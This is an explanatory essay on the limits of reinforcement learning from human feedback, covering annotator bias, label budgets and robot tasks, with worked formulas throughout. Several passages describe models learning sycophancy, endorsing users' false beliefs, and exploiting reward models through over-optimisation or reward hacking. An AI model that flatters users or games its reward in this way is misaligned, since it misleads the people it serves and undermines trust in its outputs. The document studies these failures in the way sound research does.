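# Limits of human feedback as a reward signal: annotator bias, judgement budgets and physical tasks

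## How human judgements become a reward signal, and three objections to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. In a video game, this can be the score. There is no such number for how tactful a reply is or how clear a summary is, but people can say which of two responses they prefer, and RLHF builds a reward from many of these choices.

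*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the modern form of RLHF to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips of Atari play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT established the recipe that the company then adapted for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train skills such as mathematics on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check like a test suite or a proof checker. According to Lambert, RLHF is now mainly for the style of answers and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

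### From preference labels to a trained policy

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and sample two or more answers from it for each prompt. An annotator, a person whose judgements are used as training data, reads the answers and picks the best one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers then copy the language model, give the copy a new final layer that outputs a single number, and train it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The trained copy is called the reward model. In the last stage, the original model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained in this stage is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts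 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage, where the reward model evaluated the answers instead of annotators.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

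The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 70 choose A. The best fit is the gap at which the formula gives 0.7, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A thousand annotators who split the same way would produce the same gap with less uncertainty around it. The gap doesn't depend on why the annotators split. In the group of 100, they might all lean slightly towards A and sometimes choose B by mistake, or 70 might firmly want A and 30 just as firmly want B.

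Training on the score alone tends to go wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that language models often end up writing nonsense that the reward model happens to score well. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the learned score rises while real quality falls. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The policy maximises

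average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution:

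new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

In the small case above, suppose the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. With β = 1, the optimum gives A 70% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With β = 0.5 it gives A about 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 99.98%. A weak penalty can therefore turn a majority preference into near-uniform behaviour at the optimum, though real training only approximates that optimum.

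Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known method for this, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy straight on the labels. Lambert shows that it solves the same objective as the reward-model method with the same data, so objections to the labels apply to it as well.

### Three objections

The bias objection is that the reward includes any biases the annotators share, and the policy learns them as if they were quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names cultural context and preferences for long or confident answers as biases that training can reinforce. Unlike label noise, which is random error and averages out as labels accumulate, annotator bias is a systematic deviation from what developers want the labels to measure. Collecting more labels from the same people therefore only gives a more precise estimate of the bias, without removing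 it.

Human feedback can be skewed even when annotators are not prejudiced. Casper and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe action, which annotators always value at 1, and a subtle action with a value of 10. Annotators recognise the subtle action's value in 40% of cases and miss it entirely in the rest. Most comparisons therefore favour the safe action, although the subtle one is worth more on average.

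Some recent critics doubt that the variation developers treat as noise is random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's condition during the work shifts the labels systematically. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), many labels express no stable preference. In its experiments on two datasets, inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The flips alone would be weak evidence, since removing any few members of a small panel can change its majority. The direction of the inconsistency is stronger evidence, because random errors should not lean one way.

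The budget objection is that human judgement is not available in the quantity or of the quality that training needs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout this kind of training "computationally and logistically infeasible". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a model's knowledge may come to exceed that of its annotators, who could then mark down correct answers they cannot follow and reward wrong ones that look convincing. Because of a related worry, the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for rewards grounded in the measured consequences of actions.

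One reply to the objection about quantity is that a few human labels can validate an automated judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, two authors scored answers from 24 sampled points in training, and their scores differed from an automated judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they used the same rubric as the judge, so the agreement shows that the judge applied the rubric much as they did, not that the rubric had the right criteria.

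The physical objection is that a method that works for text does not carry over to machines that act in the world. For a chatbot, one prompt and one answer make a complete rollout (one full run of the policy), so developers can generate thousands in parallel, and an annotator can judge each as soon as it appears. A robot has to carry out its actions first, and each action changes the situation it faces next. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, identifies producing rollouts as the dominant cost for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues that button presses and comparisons are hard to use in fast or real-time control because they interrupt the interaction and burden the person giving them. Another version of the objection is that human labels are too expensive for spatial tasks.

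RLHF can be applied to physical tasks, so the objection that it cannot is false if taken literally. Researchers developed the method on control problems before applying it to language, and *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several studies that used it to guide robot arms and operate grippers. The objection can still be made on grounds of cost and reliability, but the alternatives also have problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, compares rewards computed from measured quantities, fitted to human judgements and taken from pretrained models, and finds that any of them can omit something relevant or contain errors that a policy can exploit. For example, a program can compute the distance to an object from known positions, but determining whether a table is clean requires other evidence.

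### When a limit is structural

Each objection can mean either that RLHF is hard to do well or that there is a limit to how well it can work. Here, a limit is structural if more labels, more money or better engineering would not remove it.

Casper and colleagues drew a similar line in 2023, when RLHF was the main way of preparing a language model for release. They divided its problems into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could fully overcome. They called the distinction soft, and it does not match the division into three objections. They classed unrepresentative or prejudiced annotators as tractable. They also put annotators' limited view of what is happening in that group, even though their example was a striking failure. A simulated robot hand learned to move between the annotators' viewpoint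 and an object instead of towards the object, because annotators watching flat images could not tell the difference. They classed as fundamental the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, people's inability to judge difficult work, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with a single reward function.

The difference between "fundamental" and "structural" matters for budget limits. Casper and colleagues counted the cost–quality trade-off as fundamental because every budget is finite. But a larger budget eases the trade-off, so it is structural only if extra spending stops improving quality before the quality is good enough. The practical stakes have also changed, because developers can now move a task to verifiable rewards where an automatic check exists. A ceiling on RLHF then limits only one stage of training.

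| Objection | What would support a structural limit | What would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The same lean persists across larger and differently chosen groups of annotators, and controlled training carries it from labels to policy | New annotators, clearer instructions or a better fitting method remove the lean, or it came from the starting model |
| Budget | Quality levels off as labels accumulate, or skilled annotators with ample time still cannot tell good work from bad | Extra labels keep improving the policy at a price developers can pay |
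| Physical tasks | Human feedback fails on real robots however many trials they run, while another reward succeeds on the same task | Real robots learn useful tasks from an affordable amount of human feedback |

The table includes the starting model because the formula for the optimum multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward. A bias in a finished chatbot can come from either the starting model or the reward. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but they describe the exact cause as unclear.

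### Bias needs a standard

Bias is a deviation from something, so the objection that annotators are biased is incomplete until someone specifies what they deviate from. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. They may extend the designers' judgement by applying it to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact, such as a safe dose of medicine, or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave, in which case their decision carries weight even if no independent standard makes it correct.

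Annotators' different roles call for different pipelines. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and when hiring annotators they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off. That makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement. Anthropic's researchers, in work from the same year, mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating annotators as a source of evidence. Dismissing annotators who disagree is quality control in a pipeline like InstructGPT's, but it defeats the purpose when annotators are supposed to represent the public.

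One of Coyne's cases asks whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. Suppose a company's policy allows its chatbot to quote such lyrics, and an annotator prefers the answer that leaves the words out. If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the label is a mistake, and a group of annotators who regularly make it is biased. If the job is to report what the community finds offensive, and most of the community would agree with the annotator, the label is accurate and the designers would create a bias by discarding it. If the annotators have the authority to decide the question themselves, the label is a vote. Others may outvote it, but the designers have no standing to correct it.

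The meaning of the earlier 70–30 split likewise depends on the annotators' role. If they are extending the designers' judgement, the minority labels are probably errors, and a policy that almost always gives answer A has learned correctly. That same policy misrepresents community opinion if the annotators were meant to report it, because the split is then the finding. A question about dosage is a third case, where Coyne thinks a simple majority may be defensible because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority of many independent judges is very likely to be right if each judge is right more often than not.

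Instructions to annotators rarely specify which role applies. InstructGPT's guidelines asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne argues that annotators given such instructions end up answering different questions, which may partly explain why they so often disagree. This explanation is still a conjecture, and Coyne calls for experiments on how the wording of instructions affects the labels.

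## Theory: when annotator bias survives averaging and grows in training

The formulas for fitting a reward and for the best policy show that training magnifies both noise and bias, but that collecting more labels reduces only the noise. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, and one of them agrees with an opinion the user has expressed. If annotators don't favour either one, the correct gap between the two scores is zero. With 100 labels, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.2. At β = 0.1, a policy that gave each answer half the time would then give the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the typical gap is 0.02, and the policy would give the higher-scoring answer only 55% of the time.

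Now suppose that 60% of labels favour the answer that agrees with the user. The fitted gap tends to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Extra labels narrow the uncertainty around 0.41, but the right value is zero because the answers are equally good. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, so a policy that agreed with the user 50% of the time before training agrees about 98% of the time afterwards.

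Recruiting annotators who work independently does not remove a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that working conditions can shift the overall split of preferences even when no annotator influences another.

Errors can also do lasting damage when they average to zero. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value if annotators' errors are independent and equally spread for every answer. The ranking can fail if some answers are harder to judge than others. In their simulation, the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its number. An option above 0.8 seems worth double its number half the time and nothing the other half, so its average value is still its number. An option worth 0.9 then wins about half of its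 comparisons, while one worth 0.7 wins about 80%. The 0.7 option therefore gets the higher reward, and more labels would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

### From a lean in the labels to a lean in the policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy agree with users more. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's belief when the belief is false. Their main result holds for any behaviour g that can be scored in an answer:

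change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance is over answers drawn from the starting policy, r is the learned reward, and Z is the constant from the formula for the best policy. Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength. Training increases a behaviour if it tends to occur in answers with a high exponential weight, exp(r/β).

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

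change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, which nearly eliminates the effect. The policy has to be very confident, however. With the 0.41 gap and β = 0.1, a policy that starts by agreeing 1% of the time ends at 37%. One that starts at 0.01% ends at about 0.6%.

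A bias in the average reward does not always grow as optimisation gets stronger. When the KL penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so whether training increases or decreases agreement depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 1% of correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Starting from an even split, the best policy agrees about 70% of the time at β = 1 and almost never at β = 0.1.

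Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in average reward to the annotators' choices. They take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, compute the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one, and average the results. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, each pair's log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' reward scores, so the average equals the reward gap. In the worked example, this average is ln(1.5).

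Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating a positive gap in average log-odds. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the remaining 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.08, because the few very bad answers lower the average more than the others raise it. Under a strong penalty, training on these labels would slightly reduce agreement.

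This kind of bias is a preference for whatever the user already thinks. It can occur on both sides of a political dispute, so balancing the prompts between left and right would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it may arise because annotators find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but do not test, that shared mistakes make the bias worse when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers.

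### A penalty for agreement, and a check on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is the same for all such answers to a given prompt: β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the worked example the penalty is 0.41, equal to the size of the bias, and the policy stays at 50%. They prove that the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one.

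The correction needs a detector that recognises when an answer endorses a false belief. This is difficult because users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one by leaving something out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Even a perfect detector would only bring agreement back to its starting level, which may already be too high. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

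They tested for positive gaps in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The prompts were factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess, or conversations in which the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on only roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the theory does not predict more sycophancy on every prompt.

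The figure may also partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user could have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

They next sampled several answers from a different model for each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. Much of this is close to guaranteed, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the answers. The result is still informative, because a gap measured on one model's answers predicted whether agreement would rise or fall in another's. The check starts from finished reward models, so it cannot show that annotators caused the gap, and evidence for that has to come from the preference labels.

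### When annotators disagree for good reason

The 60–40 split can also arise without any bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hard geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1 the best policy uses constructions 98% of the time, the same rate at which it agreed with the user in the worked example. If only coordinates lead to the solution, repeated attempts will mostly fail in the same way.

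Slocum and colleagues show that, for two answers, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to

starting probability × (share of annotators who prefer it)^(1/β).

They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. An 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1. A slight preference between two synonyms, such as 55–45, becomes 88–12 at β = 0.1 and near certainty at β = 0.01.

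Over-representing the majority helps when the minority's labels are mistakes, because it filters them out. Slocum and colleagues suggest this may be why their own method, which preserves more of the minority's preferences, performed worse when they pushed it towards exact proportionality. The right amount of amplification depends on why annotators disagreed, which cannot be inferred from the split alone.

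Siththaranjan and colleagues study a more general version of this problem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, this information may determine whether they can afford to study.

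Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and the other 20% are low-income students. Information about the grant is worth 10 to the students and nothing to everyone else, while other content is worth 1 to the high-income users and nothing to the students. On average the grant information is worth 2 and the other content 0.8, but 80% of labels favour the other content. If the grant information were worth only 2 to the students, its average value would be 0.4 and the majority's choice would be the better one. The labels would be identical in both cases, because each records only which answer an annotator preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns such comparisons into a fixed set of scores will rank the average values wrongly for some population, even with unlimited labels.

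With more than two answers, the fitted reward may contradict the majority's preference. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to B, but B gets the highest reward. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. Without C, A would win, so the developers' choice of which answers to compare can change the result.

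Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. In this example, the supporters of A could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B. They would have to know the rule and coordinate, which is more plausible for an organised group of users than for contractors who work separately.

### What the starting policy and the KL penalty add

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can fail to match annotators' preferences even when the reward model represents them exactly, because the policy can inherit a bias from its starting point. Applying the formula for the optimal policy to a few two-answer cases separates this effect from the annotators' own bias.

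| Labels favouring agreement | Agreement in the starting policy | β | Agreement at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 50% | 80% | Any | 80% |
| 40% | 80% | 1 | 73% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.1 | 6% |

The first two cases follow the pattern of the earlier 70–30 split. In the third case, the annotators are evenly divided and the whole bias comes from the starting policy. The last two cases show why developers cannot solve the problem by adjusting β. A strong penalty keeps agreement at 73% although most annotators prefer the other answer, and a weak one nearly eliminates an answer that 40% of them prefer. A β of about 0.23 would match the annotators' preferences here, but a prompt with a different split or starting rate would generally need a different value.

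Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the policy's answers barely reflect minority preferences. If the starting policy almost never gives an answer, a reward of ordinary size cannot make it common. The researchers generated pairs of answers from two language models and found that the starting model often assigned nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward model was much less one-sided. This result probably overstates the loss of opinions. As they note, a long text usually has a far lower probability than a short one, so two answers can have very unequal probabilities even if they express the same view. The comparison is also weak evidence about the combined probability of all texts that express an opinion.

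Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues say it does, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. An example from Xiao and colleagues supports the second view. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two answers and there is no penalty, the best policy gives that answer every time. A KL penalty counteracts this, but a weak one has little effect, and any KL penalty also preserves the starting policy's preferences.

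The same thing can happen without annotators. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that training on verifiable rewards often favours a single kind of solution. If two correct answers earn the same reward and the starting policy produces one a hundred times as often as the other, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every value of β. In their experiments, quality and diversity both improved when they adjusted the rewards to make all good solutions likely.

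Annotators may still contribute to the loss of diversity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists that bias alongside causes in the training method. The explanations are compatible, because a weak penalty would exaggerate a preference for familiar text as it would any other bias.

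### Changing the objective

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. Developers can then make outputs more varied without pulling them closer to the starting policy. When the variety term has a weight of 1, the exponent in their formula disappears and each answer's share of annotators is no longer amplified. In the worked example, this lowers agreement from 98% to 60%. It cannot fall to 50% because the remaining ten-point gap comes from the annotators.

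Xiao and colleagues go further and remove the starting policy from the objective, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. Applying this objective directly damaged the model's text, because the starting policy had been supplying the knowledge of which strings of words make sense. On one small model, perplexity (lower generally means more fluent) was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Their revised method keeps the KL penalty for answers that are unlikely under the starting policy. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% and 41% on two models, so most of the mismatch remained.

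### How much depends on the assumptions

These results assume that choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, that training reaches the exact optimum and that everyone shares one reward.

People's choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model, for example by forming cycles. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that the fitted reward favours the same side as the annotators if the annotators' average lean, in log-odds, is large enough compared with the model's average error. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a lean of 0.41 is enough to guarantee this when the average error is two percentage points, but not when it is four.

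Training pushes towards 98% but only approximates the optimum in practice, so a developer who stops early will see a smaller change. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but point out that the target remains biased. The strength of the penalty also depends on the size of β relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged, so a β of 0.1 is not always a weak penalty.

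Inexact training can also make things worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a reward into a part that tracks what people would accept and a spurious part that annotators happened to reward. In its example, the reward looks accurate on the training data, but optimising it lowers the true rate of acceptance.

The assumption of one shared reward is the easiest to relax. Siththaranjan and colleagues train distributional reward models, which output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range reveals hidden context. They tested these models on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. One kind of distributional model did worse,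 at 32%, when they used its average score. When they used the low end of its range instead, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The rate fell because they chose to be cautious when the objectives conflict. That works for jailbreaks, but developers cannot determine from a distribution of scores whose judgement should prevail, and the theorem about unlimited comparisons still applies to any single ranking they derive from it.

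Another option is to stop fitting a score to the whole population. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by how far they can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction when each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. The worst-case loss for RLHF and direct preference optimisation can grow exponentially as users' choices become more decisive, or even be unlimited, depending on how developers choose the pairs of responses that users compare. Typical losses could be much smaller.

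A separate reward model for each person or group would let the chatbot in the Pell Grant example tell low-income students about the grant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* supports this approach when people have stable but different values. When annotators have no real opinion, there is nothing to personalise. When one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the paper recommends fixing the instructions. Consistency checks can miss such differences in interpretation, because each annotator may apply their own meaning consistently.

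Personalisation would not remove the bias in the worked example either. If a user likes to be agreed with, a reward model trained on that user's choices will learn this preference more accurately than a shared model would. Personalisation would also make the user the annotator, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophancy.

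## Theory: label counts, continuous motion and what annotators cannot see

Most of the results on bias hold even with unlimited labels. The objections about budgets and physical tasks instead concern how much can be learned from a limited number of labels, and what happens when annotators see only part of the behaviour they are judging.

### What one comparison can teach

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. *APReL* (2021), which presents software for teaching robots from comparisons, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection in one trajectory and slows down in another. The trajectories may differ in many ways, but the annotator's choice between them still carries at most one bit. Identifying one reward function among 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least ten comparisons.

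Most labels carry much less than a bit because annotators make mistakes. If annotators choose the better of two answers 70% of the time, and the learner had no idea which was better, each label carries about 0.12 bits. At 60%, it carries about 0.03 bits. Labels also carry little information when the learner can predict them. If it is already 99% sure which answer will win, and that confidence is justified, a label carries at most 0.08 bits on average. *APReL* therefore includes methods for choosing the comparisons that should be most informative.

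Under the Bradley–Terry model, one-sided comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap between two answers' scores. An answer that scores 5 points more than its rival wins 99.3% of the time, and one that scores 6 points more wins 99.8%. Measuring a gap near 5 to a given precision takes about 38 times as many labels as measuring a gap near zero. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute to this effect the exponential growth, with the range of the rewards, of the number of labels in earlier methods' guarantees. Their method periodically replaces the rival with a newer version of the policy, which keeps the comparisons closer, and they prove that the number of labels it needs grows only polynomially.

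Other kinds of feedback can carry more than one bit. A ranking of four answers can carry up to 4.6 bits. In small simulated grid worlds, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found that demonstrations of the task were very informative at first but soon added little. Comparisons provided more information in the end, but less efficiently.

### How many labels a reward needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a standard answer for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. In a language model, these features are usually the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, n comparisons are enough to train a policy whose average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

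C × Λ × √(d/n).

Λ is large when coverage is poor, meaning that the compared answers rarely differ in the features that matter for the best policy. C is constant for a given range of rewards and grows exponentially with that range. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on d, n and Λ in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, and a reward with twice as many features takes twice as many labels to learn equally well.

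Poor coverage can increase the number of comparisons needed more than a large number of features does. If a feature differs in only one comparison in 1,000, learning its weight takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons as if it differed in all of them. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a bound that does not depend on the number of features, but it still requires the data to cover the features well.

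The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues also requires a cautious policy, which discounts options that annotators have rarely compared. A policy that takes the highest fitted score can do badly, because a rarely compared option may score highly by chance. They construct a case with four options in which this policy loses at least 0.1 on average, whatever the number of labels. They think the KL penalty is useful partly because it discourages the policy from giving answers unlike those in the data.

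Developers can improve coverage by collecting labels on the current policy's answers as training proceeds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares this with using a fixed set of answers from the starting policy. The number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε² with the fixed set but only like ln(1/ε) with fresh answers. For an error of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and ln(1/ε) is about 4.6.

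Both factors multiply a coverage term that can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target, so behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces still takes many labels to teach. Fresh labels also require annotators to respond after every update. Kim and colleagues note that developers usually collect labels in advance because human feedback is slow and costly, and they suggest AI feedback as a source of immediate labels. A robot would also have to perform each new batch of behaviour.

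### Ten million poses

Annotators could never label every possible robot motion one by one. An arm with seven joints, each with ten possible positions, has 10⁷, or ten million, poses. A sequence of ten unrestricted poses has 10⁷⁰ possibilities. Even if each joint can only stay still or move one position up or down at each step, there are about 10³³ sequences of ten moves. Real joints move continuously, so ten positions per joint is a coarse approximation.

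The same calculation would rule out RLHF for text, even though RLHF works there. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. A reward model learns features that many answers share, so it does not need a label for each one.

A reward for motion can also depend on a few features of the outcome. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, the reward might depend on the cup's distance from the shelf, its tilt and the amount of liquid spilled. These three quantities can be used to score any sequence of poses, including ones that no annotator has seen. Zhu and colleagues extend their result to comparisons of whole trajectories by adding up the features over all the steps. The number of labels then depends on how complex the reward is, not on the number of possible poses. The robot may still need many rollouts to find a motion that scores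 well, but not all of them need human labels.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) also show, in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, that when only k of the d available features matter, the squared error falls from the order of d/n to k log(d/k)/n. If ten of 1,000 features matter, the error falls by a factor of about 22, ignoring constants. Checking every combination of ten features would be impractical, but they show that a common shortcut does nearly as well under stronger assumptions about the data.

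Better questions can further reduce the number of labels needed. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks annotators about individual features as well as whole examples, and in simulations with six features this helped most when few of the features mattered. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues note that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. They choose questions that distinguish between rewards only where the difference would affect behaviour, and their method learned more efficiently than one that tried to identify every weight.

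However, someone has to supply the features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) notes that methods for learning rewards from demonstrations need either a highly structured reward, such as a weighted sum of preset features, or enormous amounts of data. The paper's method learns a flexible reward with less data by choosing comparisons carefully, but it still cannot learn about something that neither the annotator nor the reward model can detect.

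### Contact, force and rare hazards

Force is an important example for robots, because two motions can look alike and require very different forces. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, give the example of opening a fridge and a cabinet. They trained simple readouts on the internal features of 13 visual models, using videos with synchronised force measurements. Most of the models represented when contact occurred but not how strong it was. The best one explained 17% of the variation in contact force on one dataset and 13% on another.

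These figures describe models, and annotators might do better. Tristram and colleagues cite evidence that people use an object's appearance to anticipate its weight. The readouts were also nearly linear, so they could have missed information the models represented in a more complicated way. Still, a reward model built on such features would have trouble learning a preference for gentle handling from video, even if the labels were perfect.

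Touch sensors can supply some of the missing information. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, trained a reward on readings from sensors in a robot's fingers, using successful and failed demonstrations. Adding it to the ordinary task reward raised the success rate for picking up a real cube from 37% to 97%. This shows that touch helps, but not how well human judgements of video would have worked, because the baseline used only the task reward. The method rescales each sequence of readings by its largest value, so it learns the pattern of contact and could miss the difference between a firm grip and a crushing one if both produce the same pattern.

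Better hardware can sometimes make force visible. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a flexible gripper that bends when it presses on something. After calibration, a model estimates the force from the bending, and the robot can use these estimates to pick berries or grasp empty cans without a force sensor. For tasks like these, the limit comes from the choice of camera and gripper, and better engineering can remove it.

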